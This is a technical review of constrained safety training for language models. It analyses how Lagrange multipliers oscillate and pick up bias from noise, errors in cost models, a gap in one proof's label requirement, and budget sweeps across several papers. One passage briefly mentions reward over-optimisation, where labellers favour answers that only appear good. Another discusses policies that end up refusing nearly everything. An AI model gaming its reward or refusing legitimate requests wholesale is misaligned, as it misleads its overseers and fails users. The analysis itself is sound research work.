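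OmniSafe includes a PID multiplier and describes it as more stable than the ordinary one. The public Safe RLHF settings list a starting value and a learning rate for the multiplier but no proportional or derivative terms, so runs that copy these settings use only integral control.

### What averaging does to noise

Training programs estimate the expected cost from a limited number of responses. If the responses are independent, the standard error of an average over 128 of them is 1/√128, or about 9%, of the standard deviation of individual costs. For the earlier policy, with 80% of its responses at −6.25 and 20% at +10, that standard deviation is 6.5 points, so an average of 128 is typically off by about 0.6 points, and an average of 16 by about 1.6.

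A moving average over 128 costs includes responses from earlier policies, which introduces delay. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* describes a batch size of 16. If each training step adds 16 costs, the window covers eight steps and the costs in it are 3.5 steps old on average, in a run of only 20 steps. That delay would be well into the range that enlarges the multiplier's cycle. However, the paper's settings table lists 16 as the batch size for each of four processors. If each processor adds its own 16 costs, the window covers two steps and the average age is half a step.

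With the additive rule, the window helps little. Without a window, a response's cost enters one update with a weight of α/16. With a window of 128, it enters eight updates with a weight of α/128 each, which adds up to the same α/16. The multiplier moves more smoothly, but noise still moves it just as far over a longer stretch because the rule was already adding up the errors. Sampling more responses from the current policy at each step reduces the noise without adding delay, but it takes more computation.

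Averaging is more useful with a PID multiplier because its proportional and derivative terms react directly to each measurement. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the inputs to both terms for this reason.

Noise in the cost estimate also starts small new oscillations, because every random error moves the multiplier slightly off its right value. These oscillations fade with good damping. Without damping they accumulate, and even a run that began at exactly the right multiplier and cost would end up oscillating.

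### Noise near zero

When the policy is safely under budget, the right multiplier is zero. Noise in the cost estimate can then only make the multiplier too high, because overestimates can raise it but it can't go below zero.

The size of this effect follows from the additive rule. Suppose that the true average cost stays m points under budget and that each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of s. Let Y be the amount that the floor at zero cuts off in an update, so that:

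λ_new − Y = λ − αm + α · error

Once the multiplier has settled into a steady pattern, its average no longer changes, so the average of Y must be αm. The average of λ² no longer changes either. At least one of λ_new and Y is always zero, so squaring both sides and averaging gives:

average λ = (α²(m² + s²) − average Y²) / (2αm)

The average of Y² is at least the square of its average, α²m². Therefore:

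average λ ≤ αs² / (2m)

The average multiplier is close to this limit when the noise is much larger than the margin. With a learning rate of 0.04 and an error of 1.6 points, the average is at most 0.05 if the policy is one point under budget, but about 0.5 if the policy is only 0.1 points under. The multiplier can therefore impose a noticeable penalty on a policy that already satisfies its constraint.

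In a real run, the penalty would lower the policy's cost, which widens the margin and shrinks the penalty. The policy still ends up somewhat safer and less helpful than the budget requires. With a margin of 0.1, the average takes hundreds of updates to build up, so short runs may not show this effect. A moving average doesn't remove the bias, since each response keeps the same total weight.

The logarithmic rule largely avoids this problem, because its steps are tiny when the multiplier is small. The derivative term of a PID multiplier has its own bias, because it counts increases in cost and ignores decreases. If the true cost is constant and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the recorded increase still averages about 0.56 times s.

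### Errors that averaging does not remove

Scoring more responses reduces sampling noise but does not correct errors in the cost model. Suppose that 10% of a policy's responses are harmful in a way the cost model misses, so it scores them −4 when they should score +4. The measured average is then 0.8 points too low. Scoring a million responses would not remove this error, and the multiplier would settle with the true average 0.8 points over budget.

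This kind of error can also grow during training. If the policy produces more of the misjudged responses, the measured cost falls and the multiplier falls too, which lightens the penalty on every other kind of harm. The training curves would look like those of a successful run, so detecting the error requires judgments from outside the cost model, such as new human labels on the current policy's responses.

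### Estimating cost from repeated labels

The theoretical algorithm in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* uses such labels at every multiplier update. It takes the logit of each response's share of unsafe labels, then averages these logits across responses. This avoids a learned cost model's errors but fails when all the labels for a response agree, because the logit is minus infinity for a share of 0 and plus infinity for a share of 1.

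Agreement of this kind is common for responses that are clearly safe:

| True cost | Chance that ten labels all agree | Labels needed to bring the chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 8 |
| −1 | 4% | 15 |
| −3 | 62% | 95 |
| −6.25 | 98% | about 2,400 |

The printed algorithm doesn't limit the logits, so a single response with unanimous labels makes the average infinite. The next update would then set the multiplier to zero or its maximum. If one response has only safe labels and another has only unsafe ones, the average is undefined.

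The proof rules this out by requiring enough labels. It assumes that true costs lie between −C and C, and shows that with high probability every observed share is within some distance ε of the true one. The error from converting shares to costs is then at most W · ε, where:

W = 1 / ((σ(C) + ε) · (σ(−C) − ε))

This limit is valid only if ε is smaller than σ(−C), the lowest possible chance of an unsafe label. In that case, no observed share can reach 0 or 1. With too few labels to meet this condition, W is negative and the bound is meaningless. The paper's main theorem doesn't state the condition, although the discussion after it calls for many labels.

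If C is 3, ε must be below 0.047. The formula for ε also depends on the number of possible prompts and responses, so with sequences of 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the condition requires more than two million labels per response. Most of that number comes from a loose step in the proof, which covers every possible prompt and response but only needs to cover the responses the algorithm samples. With 100 responses in each of 20 rounds and a 5% chance of failure, the tighter version still requires about 5,600 labels per response.

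A simple repair is to clip each estimate to the range from −C to C. The proof already assumes that true costs lie in this range, and a later step applies the same bound to the estimated average. Clipping makes both steps valid for any number of labels, with W equal to about 22 when C is 3. A small number of labels would still be uninformative. With ten labels, most responses with a true cost of −2 or below would receive either the clipped value or a very rough estimate, and the average would have a systematic error that more responses couldn't remove.

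The experiments avoid this difficulty by scoring responses with the unified Beaver cost model. Using this model keeps each update finite and takes little compute, but it reintroduces the model's errors.

### A guarantee for the average policy

The same paper proves that its algorithm comes close to the best reward and to meeting the budget as the data and the number of rounds grow. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn uniformly at random from all the rounds, not to the policy from the last round.

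The additive rule explains why an average is easier to guarantee. Each update raises the multiplier by at least α times the excess cost, so as long as the multiplier stays below its maximum, the average excess cost over T updates is at most:

(final multiplier − starting multiplier) / (αT)

If the multiplier rises from 1 to 5 over 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.04, the average cost exceeds the budget by at most 0.1 points. This holds no matter how much individual costs vary, because costs below the budget offset costs above it.

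The earlier example with three policies shows how a good average can hide unsuitable policies. At a budget of 0, the selective policy is best just below the right multiplier, and its cost of 1 raises the multiplier by α. The refusing policy is best just above it, and its cost of −2 lowers the multiplier by 2α. Training repeats a pattern of two selective policies for every refusing one, which on average is exactly the best mixture for that budget. But neither policy is suitable on its own, because the selective one is over budget and the refusing one declines nearly everything.

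To get the theorem's guarantee, developers would have to keep all the policies and choose one at random for each request. If they instead chose one at random and released it to everyone, they would meet the budget only in expectation over the draw. In the example, the released policy would have a two-thirds chance of being permanently over budget. The theorem doesn't cover averaging the networks' parameters.

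Developers normally release a single checkpoint, and the researchers evaluated the model they had after 20 steps. If the multiplier is still oscillating, the safety of that checkpoint depends on where in the cycle training stopped. In the two-variable example, it could be anywhere from 5 points over budget to 5 points under. A sensible precaution is to measure several late checkpoints on separate prompts, choose one that meets the budget, and then measure it again on fresh prompts, since the chosen checkpoint tends to look safer in the first measurement than it is.

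### A budget measured in tokens

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) helps test whether these troubles come from the vague units of learned cost models, because it limits the average length of a model's responses. The cost is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so it has a meaningful unit, a real zero and no measurement error for any single response.

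They trained models to solve math problems and first tried the standard method. It defines the cost as (L − B)/B, where L is the response's length and B is the budget. The multiplier follows the additive rule, up to a maximum. With a budget of 550 tokens, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's average response shrank to fewer than ten tokens during training, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 8% before the model recovered.

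Liu and colleagues explain that this cost rewards the policy for shortening every response whenever the multiplier is above zero, including responses that are already within budget. They change the cost that the policy learns from so that a response within budget has zero cost and a longer one is penalized only for the part above the budget. The multiplier's update rule stays the same and still uses the ordinary average length.

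| Model and budget | Cost used to train the policy | Accuracy on four tests | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 550 | Standard | 37.2% | 576 |
| | Clipped | 37.2% | 566 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, 1,500 | Standard | 47.4% | 3,281 |
| | Clipped | 48.3% | 2,119 |

The first model's collapse was barely visible in its final results and would not have been apparent from those results alone. The standard cost also caused an early collapse in the second model, and the finished model wrote much longer answers. Both versions exceeded 1,500 tokens on the tests, which used different problems from training and allowed far longer responses.

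Two details of the method probably made the collapse worse. First, the multiplier falls slowly, because even an empty response is only one budget's length under budget. At a step size of 0.002, which the team used in some runs, a multiplier of 0.1 needs at least 50 updates to return to zero. Second, the training algorithm rescales scores within each group of responses to the same prompt, subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If all the responses in a group are correct, or all are wrong, they differ only in length, and the multiplier cancels out of the rescaled scores. A multiplier of 0.001 then pushes towards shorter responses as strongly as one of 0.3. With the clipped cost, a group in which every response is within budget and has the same reward produces no push.

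Measuring cost in tokens let Liu and colleagues calculate a maximum multiplier low enough that a long correct answer always scores above a short wrong one, which would be hard to do with learned cost scores. With the clipped cost, changing the multiplier's step size tenfold made little difference to accuracy or length. But using a meaningful unit did not prevent the instability, and a perfectly accurate cost model would not prevent it either.

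A linear penalty has a similar weakness in safety training, since it keeps rewarding the policy for lowering the scores of answers that are already safe. A model that refuses everything would be the counterpart of a ten-token answer. Liu and colleagues didn't test their remedy on a safety constraint.

### Evidence from language model safety training

Direct evidence of oscillation is much stronger for simulated robots than for language models. Stooke and colleagues show repeated cycles in individual runs, at several cost limits and across many learning rates. The clearest example from language model safety training is the oscillating stretch in the trace from Ji, Chen and colleagues, which covers a single run.

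The short trace in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* could show either the first half of a cycle or a single overshoot before the multiplier stabilizes. Liu and colleagues describe a collapse in language model training, but it concerned length and was one deep overshoot followed by recovery.

The difference between the two fields may be real, because language model training usually includes a KL penalty, which should damp the cycle, while the robot experiments had no such penalty towards a fixed reference policy in their objective. The difference may also reflect how long researchers tracked the multiplier. Stooke and colleagues plotted it over the first 500 updates of a much longer run, enough for about eight cycles of the two-variable example. A run of 20 updates would cover only a third of one cycle.

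## How much do results change when the budget changes?

A small change in the budget may have no effect, or it may change the trained model considerably. It has no effect while the model would stay within the budget even without the constraint. The multiplier reacts most strongly when the budget is close to the lowest cost the model can reach. A sweep of budgets on sampled responses shows this pattern clearly. Training runs are harder to interpret, because in one published sweep the results changed far more than the changes in budget could explain.

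### What theory predicts

Chittepu and colleagues derive an explicit formula for the dual function:

g(λ) = β · E_x[log E_ref[exp((r − λc)/β)]] + λτ

Here E_x is an average over prompts, and E_ref is an average over the reference model's responses to one prompt. Developers can therefore estimate g by sampling from the reference model, without training a new policy for each multiplier.

The slope of g is the budget minus the expected cost of the best policy. Its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is V/β. V is the variance of cost among the best policy's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Raising the multiplier slightly therefore lowers the expected cost by V/β times the increase. When the budget binds, the expected cost has to equal the budget, which gives:

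change in λ ≈ −(β/V) · change in τ

Differences between prompts don't count towards V. If every reply to a dangerous prompt has a cost of +2 and every reply to a harmless one has a cost of −8, costs vary across prompts, but V is zero. No multiplier can lower the average cost in that case, because the policy has no lower-cost reply to switch to on any prompt.

The multiplier λ is also the rate at which the best attainable objective changes with the budget, and this rate rises as the budget tightens. Tightening the budget by δ lowers the best attainable objective by about λδ + (β/2V)δ².

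The objective includes the KL penalty, so its change differs from the change in helpfulness. Differentiating the expected reward in the same way shows that it changes by Cov(r, c)/V per point of budget, where Cov(r, c) is the covariance of reward and cost among responses to the same prompt, again averaged over prompts. If safer replies also tend to be more helpful, Cov(r, c) is negative, and a tighter budget raises the expected reward.

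Suppose one prompt has two possible replies. A detailed reply has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. The reference model gives each half the time, and β is 1. Without a constraint, the best policy has an expected cost of 1.8, so any budget above that has no effect.

| Budget | Share of detailed replies | Expected reward | Multiplier | Rise in multiplier per point of tightening |
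|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 2.25 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 25% | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.33 |
| −1.9 | 2.5% | 0.08 | 1.67 | 2.6 |
| −1.99 | 0.25% | 0.01 | 2.25 | 25 |

When the budget is near −2, the lowest possible cost, the multiplier is about 100 times more sensitive to budget changes than it is at a budget of zero. The expected reward still falls by 0.75 for each point the budget is lowered. A sharp rise in the multiplier is therefore a sign that the budget is close to infeasible, not necessarily that the model's behaviour is changing faster.

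Results can also change while the multiplier stays the same. In the earlier example with three policies and no KL penalty, the multiplier is 2 for every budget between 1 and −2. Over that range, the best attainable reward falls from 8 to 2 as the developers replace the selective policy with the refusing one.

### A sweep on sampled responses

Chittepu and colleagues tested eight budgets for choosing among 20 Llama responses. For each budget, they searched for the multiplier at which the estimated slope of the dual function is zero. Running the search on all 10,000 resamples of their calibration data took only about two minutes.

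| Budget | Multiplier | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2 and −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5 | No solution | – |

As the budget tightens, the average cost falls smoothly, but the multiplier rises much more steeply at the tight end. Tightening the budget by a quarter of a point raises the multiplier by 0.2 at the loose end of the binding range and by almost 16 at the tight end. By the formula, V must have fallen about 80-fold between those two steps. This is expected because a heavily penalised selection nearly always picks the lowest-cost of the 20 responses, which leaves almost no variation in cost.

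The sweep results don't include helpfulness at each budget, but the multipliers bound how much is lost when the budget is tightened. The multiplier is the helpfulness lost per point of budget, so the loss from each step lies between the step size times the multiplier at one end of the step and the step size times the multiplier at the other.

| Step | Loss in the objective, in reward points |
|---|---|
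| −3.5 to −3.75 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| −3.75 to −4 | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| −4 to −4.25 | 0.15 to 0.42 |
| −4.25 to −4.5 | 0.42 to 4.3 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer a response with a 0.15-point advantage only 54% of the time, but one with a 4.3-point advantage 99% of the time. Moving from −3.75 to −4 is therefore a minor change, while moving from −4.25 to −4.5 might be a drastic one.

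These limits are rough because Chittepu and colleagues used values near the top of the range from their resamples. That range is probably widest where the multiplier is most sensitive, so 17.4 may be well above the true value. The limits are also rough because the formula describes a policy that samples responses with probabilities set by β, while their method always picks the highest-scoring response. The two are close only if β is small compared with the differences in score, and Chittepu and colleagues don't report the β they used.

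An error in the measured cost has the same effect on the multiplier as a change in the budget. If the measured cost is 0.1 points too high near a budget of −4, the multiplier is roughly 0.1 to 0.4 too high. Between −4.25 and −4.5, the same error would raise the multiplier by about 6 on average.

Chittepu and colleagues prove a limit on the error in the multiplier, but it's too loose to be useful here. Suppose that rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, and that β and the largest allowed multiplier are both 1. With 20 responses per prompt, the theorem guarantees only that the estimated cost is off by no more than about 345 points, although no estimate on this scale could be off by more than 2. The sweep is better evidence that 20 responses were enough, because the average cost came out just under each budget from −3.5 to −4.5.

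The calibrated multiplier also worked as intended for Qwen-2.5-3B, where it was 2.0, and for the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Developers who reuse a calibrated multiplier should choose among at least as many responses as they used for calibration, because the multiplier would penalise cost too heavily with fewer.

### Why a GPT judge noticed little change

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the Llama responses barely changed with the multiplier. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge merging helpfulness and harmlessness.

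*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* gives this explanation some support. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores that GPT-4 gave the models rose together. The paper suggests that the test questions were sensitive, and that GPT-4 tends to rate safer models as more helpful on such questions.

If the judge merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one overall impression, that explains why the two ratings move together, but not why both stay flat. That would require the gain in safety to cancel out the loss in helpfulness. For three other methods, which apply the combined score to each token as the model writes, GPT-4o-mini gave higher harmlessness ratings as the multiplier rose, so it could detect a multiplier's effect when the effect was large enough.

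A simpler explanation is that choosing among 20 responses from the same frozen model changed the text only slightly. In the sweep, the average cost fell by 0.63 points as the multiplier rose from 0 to 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator comparing two responses that far apart would pick the higher-cost one as more harmful about 65% of the time. A judge that rates each response on its own, on a scale from 1 to 10, could easily miss such a difference.

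Chittepu and colleagues recommend checking the constraint with learned models, which is reasonable because a budget limits a cost model's output. But this check doesn't show whether readers would find the responses safer. The cost model they trained and the unified Beaver cost model they used for scoring both learned from data with the same annotation scheme, so they may miss the same problems. Human ratings at several multipliers would be stronger evidence.

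### A sweep with training

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* trained the policy itself in its budget sweep, for only 20 steps in its standard setting. One Beaver cost model guided the multiplier, and a different one produced the final scores. The table reverses the sign of the published harmlessness scores, so a higher cost means more harm.

| Budget | Cost on test prompts | Helpfulness |
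|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

Models trained with looser budgets were more helpful and more harmful, as theory predicts. If the four runs differed only by chance, their costs would fall in this order one time in 24, so the result is modest evidence that the budget had an effect.

The size of the effect is much harder to believe. The test cost rose by 8.1 points, about 40 times as much as the budget, which rose by 0.2. If every run had settled at its budget, the average training costs would have differed by only 0.2 points.

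The difference in units between the two cost models can't fully explain these results, because it would multiply every budget change by about the same factor. Instead, the test cost rose by 58 points per point of budget from 1.4 to 1.495, by about 300 per point from 1.495 to 1.5, and by 11 per point from 1.5 to 1.6.

The 5.7-point rise in helpfulness when the budget goes from 1.495 to 1.5 is especially suspicious, because with plain gradient steps and the listed settings, that change would alter the multiplier by only 0.5% at the first update. Four other policies in the same paper used a fixed multiplier of 3, with reward data cut from the full set to 1% of it. Their helpfulness fell by only 0.8 points, from 0.14 to −0.69. This suggests that training with a fixed multiplier was fairly stable and the short adaptive stage added most of the variation.

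The most likely explanation is that the runs stopped while the multiplier was still changing. A tighter budget would then raise the multiplier sooner, and small differences could grow over later steps. In that case, the sweep shows the budget's effect on 20 steps of training rather than on a settled policy. Readers can't separate these two effects without repeated runs.

The whole sweep conflicts with the paper's other results, as noted earlier for the budget of 1.495. Even the strictest budget produced a test cost of only −2.47, while the four policies with a fixed multiplier of 3 had costs between −10.6 and −12.1.

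The paper also claims that the adaptive version clearly beats a fixed multiplier of 2, which makes the conflict worse. If the sweep's scores for 1.495 are right, the policy with a multiplier of 2 must have scored more than 10 points lower on helpfulness, or more than 13 points worse on harm, than the policy with a multiplier of 3. That is implausible, because the paper ranks the policies with multipliers of 2, 3 and 4 above almost all the competing methods.

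Reversing the sign of either column wouldn't fix the sweep's results, because looser budgets would then produce safer or less helpful models. Until someone repeats these runs, the table is unreliable evidence of how much results differ between budgets of 1.4 and 1.6.

### Are fixed weights a fair comparison?

When Dai and colleagues compared seven fixed cost weights with the adaptive multiplier, they didn't vary the budget. In their plot of GPT-4's judgments, the fixed weights form a trade-off curve, and the adaptive method is a single point beyond it.

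This design favors the fixed weights in one respect, because it tests seven of them and plots only one result for the adaptive method. That single point beyond the curve is a real result, but it doesn't show whether the adaptive method would keep its advantage under a stricter or looser budget, where it might have landed on or behind the curve.

The grid of weights is also coarse, with nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. The fixed runs may differ from the adaptive run in more than the weight. They use the formula r − νc, where ν is the fixed weight, and don't divide by 1 + λ as the adaptive version does. If the fixed runs handled the KL penalty in the usual way, its relative strength also differed between the two methods.

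Another concern is that a harmlessness win partly reflects helpfulness. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* reproduces its GPT-4 judge prompts, which come from Dai and colleagues. The harmlessness prompt includes the instruction that a response which already meets the safety criteria "has to try to bring more helpful information". This counts against policies that refuse too often. Policies trained with high fixed weights would therefore look worse on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while a safe and informative policy would look better on both.

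A more convincing test would be to train the adaptive method at several budgets and record where the multiplier settles each time. Researchers could then train a second policy at each budget with the multiplier fixed at that value from the start. If the adaptive policies still did better, the changes in the multiplier during training would explain the difference. If the results were the same, the adaptive method's advantage would be that it finds a suitable multiplier automatically.

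### Evidence from simulated robots

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar comparison on eight simulated robot tasks, four involving navigation and four involving movement under a velocity safety constraint. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using 10 random seeds. They plotted average return (total reward) against average cost over the last 5% of training.

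The slope of such a curve is the return an agent gains for each extra unit of allowed cost. In theory, the slope equals the multiplier, so tightening the limit loses more return where the curve is steep. Spoor and colleagues found that the best multiplier depended heavily on the task. The slope also changed within a task, so tightening the limit by the same amount could reduce a robot's return much more at one cost limit than at another.

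One study compared the best fixed multiplier for each cost limit with two automatic methods, the additive update and a PID multiplier. It used limits of 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for velocity. Neither automatic method was consistently better than the other, and their relative performance depended strongly on the limit.

These 2,480 training runs are much stronger evidence about budgets than either language model sweep. They also weaken conclusions from comparisons at a single budget. Dai and colleagues' adaptive method beat fixed weights at one budget, and Chittepu and colleagues compared methods at one budget per model. Either ranking could change at a different budget.

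*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed multipliers, from 0.3 to 1,000, in five simulated environments and found that the useful range varied. Agents kept more than 75% of their unpenalised return at multipliers up to 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. Some of this 30-fold difference may reflect different units of reward and cost, which is also a reason not to reuse a multiplier from one language model study in another.

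Spoor and colleagues recommend testing limits from both the flat and the steep parts of the curve. This advice also applies to language models, although the exact numbers from robot tasks don't transfer to them, as they usually train with a KL penalty and a learned cost. In the Llama sweep, following it would mean comparing methods at budgets such as −3.75 and −4.25, where the multipliers are 0.27 and 1.66, as well as at −4.

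## Can a budget be tied to something measurable, or be done without?

A budget can be tied to something measurable, such as the share of responses that people label harmful, but someone still has to choose a number or a standard. Replacing the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty keeps the budget and adds a weight that developers have to set. The proposals below solve different problems with the cost scale.

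| What the limit refers to | Affected by a shifted zero? | Affected by a changed unit? | What developers still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The point where a score stops tracking quality | No | No | The outside measure of quality |
| Improvement over the reference model | No | Yes | The size of the improvement |
| Rate of harmful responses | No | No | The tolerated rate and the labelling rules |
| Average cost plus a safety margin | Yes | Only if the budget isn't zero | The budget and the tolerated chance of failure |
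| A baseline's whole cost distribution | No | No | The baseline |
| Average cost, with a fixed penalty | Yes | Yes | The budget and the weight |

### Stopping where a score stops tracking quality

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, set limits where over-optimisation begins. They call this the "proxy point", the score beyond which further increases lower real quality, and train the policy to reach it but not exceed it.

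They had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the line matched the wording of a human-written one, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. For the outside measure, they averaged several other automatic metrics of text quality and diversity, because human ratings would have been expensive.

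To find the proxy points, they trained policies on one reward at a time without a KL penalty, using five random seeds each. The outside measure rose at first and then fell, and the proxy point is the reward score where it peaked. They also fitted a surface to the results from both rewards, and it peaked at a different pair of scores from the two separate proxy points. Limits based on this joint peak worked better, so the right limit for one score can depend on the other rewards the policy is trained on.

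The best constrained method kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring both scores to equal their limits. Its multipliers could be negative, which let training push a score back down after it passed its limit. This method beat ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten trial runs to choose those weights, as many as they used to find the proxy points. Limits set 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

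The search uses the most compute, with ten runs of 128,000 steps, or 1.28 million steps in total, before the constrained run begins. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a shorter method that adjusts the limits during a single run of 256,000 steps, using periodic measurements of quality. It performed well, but it sometimes settled on a pair of limits that was better than similar pairs but not the best overall. They caution that few pairs of limits were achievable in this task, so the search may have started close to a good answer.

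Limits found this way adjust to the score's zero and unit, so if every score doubles, the proxy point doubles too. But the search has to be repeated for each new scoring model, and its result can vary between runs. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the method as a baseline with a learned reward model, repeats the search several times, and keeps the most cautious limit.

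Moskovitz and colleagues didn't test a harmfulness score. For a cost model, the proxy point would only show how strict a budget can usefully be. If human labellers found 20% of responses harmful at an average cost of −1, and 5% at both −5 and −8, lowering the cost below −5 would gain nothing, so −5 would be the strictest useful budget. Developers would still have to decide whether 5% is acceptable, or whether −3 would be a better compromise with helpfulness. An outside measure that combined helpfulness and safety would have a single best point, but its designers would already have decided how to weigh one against the other.

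The outside measure can also be wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) point out that labellers sometimes choose answers that only appear to match what they want. A developer with good labels could also use them more simply, by stopping training when quality begins to fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists this kind of early stopping as one remedy. However, when training uses several scores, each may stop being useful at a different time, and separate limits are meant to handle that case.

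### Measuring from the reference model

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, state the limit as an improvement over the reference model. They use a safety score, which is cost with the sign reversed. In terms of cost, their constraint is:

E_ref[c] − E_π[c] ≥ m

E_ref[c] is the reference model's average cost, E_π[c] is the trained policy's average cost on the same prompts, and m is the required margin. If the reference model averages 1 and the margin is 4, the policy must average −3 or lower. So if the reference model's average cost is known, subtracting the margin from it gives an ordinary budget.

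The two forms differ when the cost scale changes. Shifting the scale's zero point cancels out, as it does with a budget set from a starting cost. This holds even if the shift varies from prompt to prompt, because both averages use the same prompts. A change of unit doesn't cancel out. If all costs double, a margin of 4 is only as strict as a margin of 2 was before.

Dividing the improvement by the standard deviation of the reference model's costs for the same prompt would also cancel the unit, so a margin of 1 would mean an improvement of one standard deviation. But the size of that improvement would depend on the reference model. It would be small if the reference model gives nearly identical answers whenever it is given the same prompt, and much larger if it mixes refusals with dangerous answers.

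In PeCAN, one of the fixed-multiplier methods mentioned earlier, the margin form also lets Huang and colleagues train without a separate cost model. They first train one model on helpfulness preferences and another on safety preferences. A response's safety score is β times the difference between its log-probability under the safety model and under the reference model. This score is correct only up to an unknown amount for each prompt. An absolute budget would require knowing that amount, but it cancels in a margin.

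For their other method, MoCAN, they used the first-round Beaver cost model and a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and used these samples to calculate the multiplier for eight margins, without training a policy for each trial value of the multiplier. The margins ranged from −1.4, which allows the policy to become more harmful than the reference model, to 5.4. They then fine-tuned the model with each multiplier held fixed.

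The measured improvements closely matched the predictions, and the policies came close to meeting their margins. This is good evidence that a multiplier calculated in advance can carry over to a trained policy. But the same cost model produced both the predictions and the measurements, so the match is only weak evidence that people would notice the improvements. In GPT-4 comparisons, higher multipliers tended to give safer but less helpful models, as expected.

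Huang and colleagues also prove that small errors in the cost model cause only small shortfalls in the margin. The proof measures these errors on responses from the reference model. If training moves the policy towards responses that the reference model rarely produces, a cost model can be accurate by this measure and still misjudge many of the policy's responses.

### Limiting the rate of harmful responses

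A limit such as "at most 5% of responses are harmful" is easier to interpret than a limit on average logits. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* comes close to such a limit because its cost is the predicted probability that a response is labeled unsafe. If those probabilities are calibrated, the average cost is the expected share of unsafe responses.

A simpler version assigns a cost of 1 to each response that a classifier flags as unsafe and 0 to the rest. Reinforcement learning can use this cost directly, although the cost doesn't fall when a response becomes slightly less harmful but is still flagged. The budget is then a limit on the share of flagged responses, and developers have to correct it for the classifier's mistakes.

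The correction can be worked out from a labelled sample. On 1,000 test examples from the Safe RLHF dataset, a version of the *Certifiable Safe RLHF* classifier trained on the same dataset made these errors:

| Human label | Responses | Classifier errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 466 | 22 flagged as unsafe | 4.7% |
| Unsafe | 534 | 8 missed | 1.5% |

If developers tolerate a true rate of 5%, the classifier should flag 98.5% of the harmful responses and 4.7% of the safe ones:

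0.05 × 0.985 + 0.95 × 0.047 = 0.094

The matching budget is therefore 9.4%. A 5% budget would be almost impossible to meet without making nearly every response safe, because false alarms alone use up most of it.

The sample is too small to determine this budget exactly. The standard error of the false-alarm rate is about one percentage point, so the 95% range for the budget is roughly 7.6% to 11.2%. Conversely, a policy that met a budget of 9.4% exactly could have a true rate from about 3% to 7%.

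A larger problem is that the error rates may change during training. In the expert review of 1,000 responses from the *Certifiable Safe RLHF* policy, described earlier, the classifier passed 898 responses, and experts judged 56 of those unsafe. The classifier therefore missed at least 35% of the unsafe responses (56 of 158, if all 102 flagged responses were unsafe). The comparison isn't exact, because that experiment used different prompts and classifier training data. But if the miss rate rose from 1.5% to 35% and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, a budget of 9.4% would allow a true rate of about 7.8%. Developers therefore have to renew the labelled sample with responses from the current policy as it changes.

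Rates are also hard to enforce because batch estimates are noisy. In a batch of 128 responses, a true flagged rate of 9.4% means 12 flags on average, but the count typically varies by about 3. Enforcement is harder when the tolerated rate is small, because most batches then contain very few harmful responses to learn from.

Like safe/unsafe labels, a rate also does not distinguish mild from severe harm. Separate limits for the two would address this, but each limit would need its own tolerated rate and enough labelled examples.

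### Adding a safety margin and a final test

The methods so far aim to bring an estimate under a limit, but the estimate can fall below the limit by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains against a deliberately pessimistic estimate, then tests the finished model on prompts kept out of training. If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can go back to an earlier model.

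The pessimistic constraint is:

average cost + K · standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

K depends on the batch size, the number of test prompts and δ, the tolerated chance of returning an over-budget model. It also includes two multipliers, 4 and 2, which the researchers chose because they balanced safety and helpfulness well. With their δ of 0.1 and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.97 for a batch of 32 responses and 0.50 for a batch of 128.

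This margin can be larger than the differences between published budgets. The earlier policy, with 80% of its responses at −6.25 and 20% at +10, has an average cost of −3 and a standard deviation of 6.5. Its pessimistic cost is +0.2 when K is 0.50 and +3.3 when K is 0.97, so it exceeds a budget of zero either way. A policy whose responses all cost −3 has the same average but easily meets that budget.

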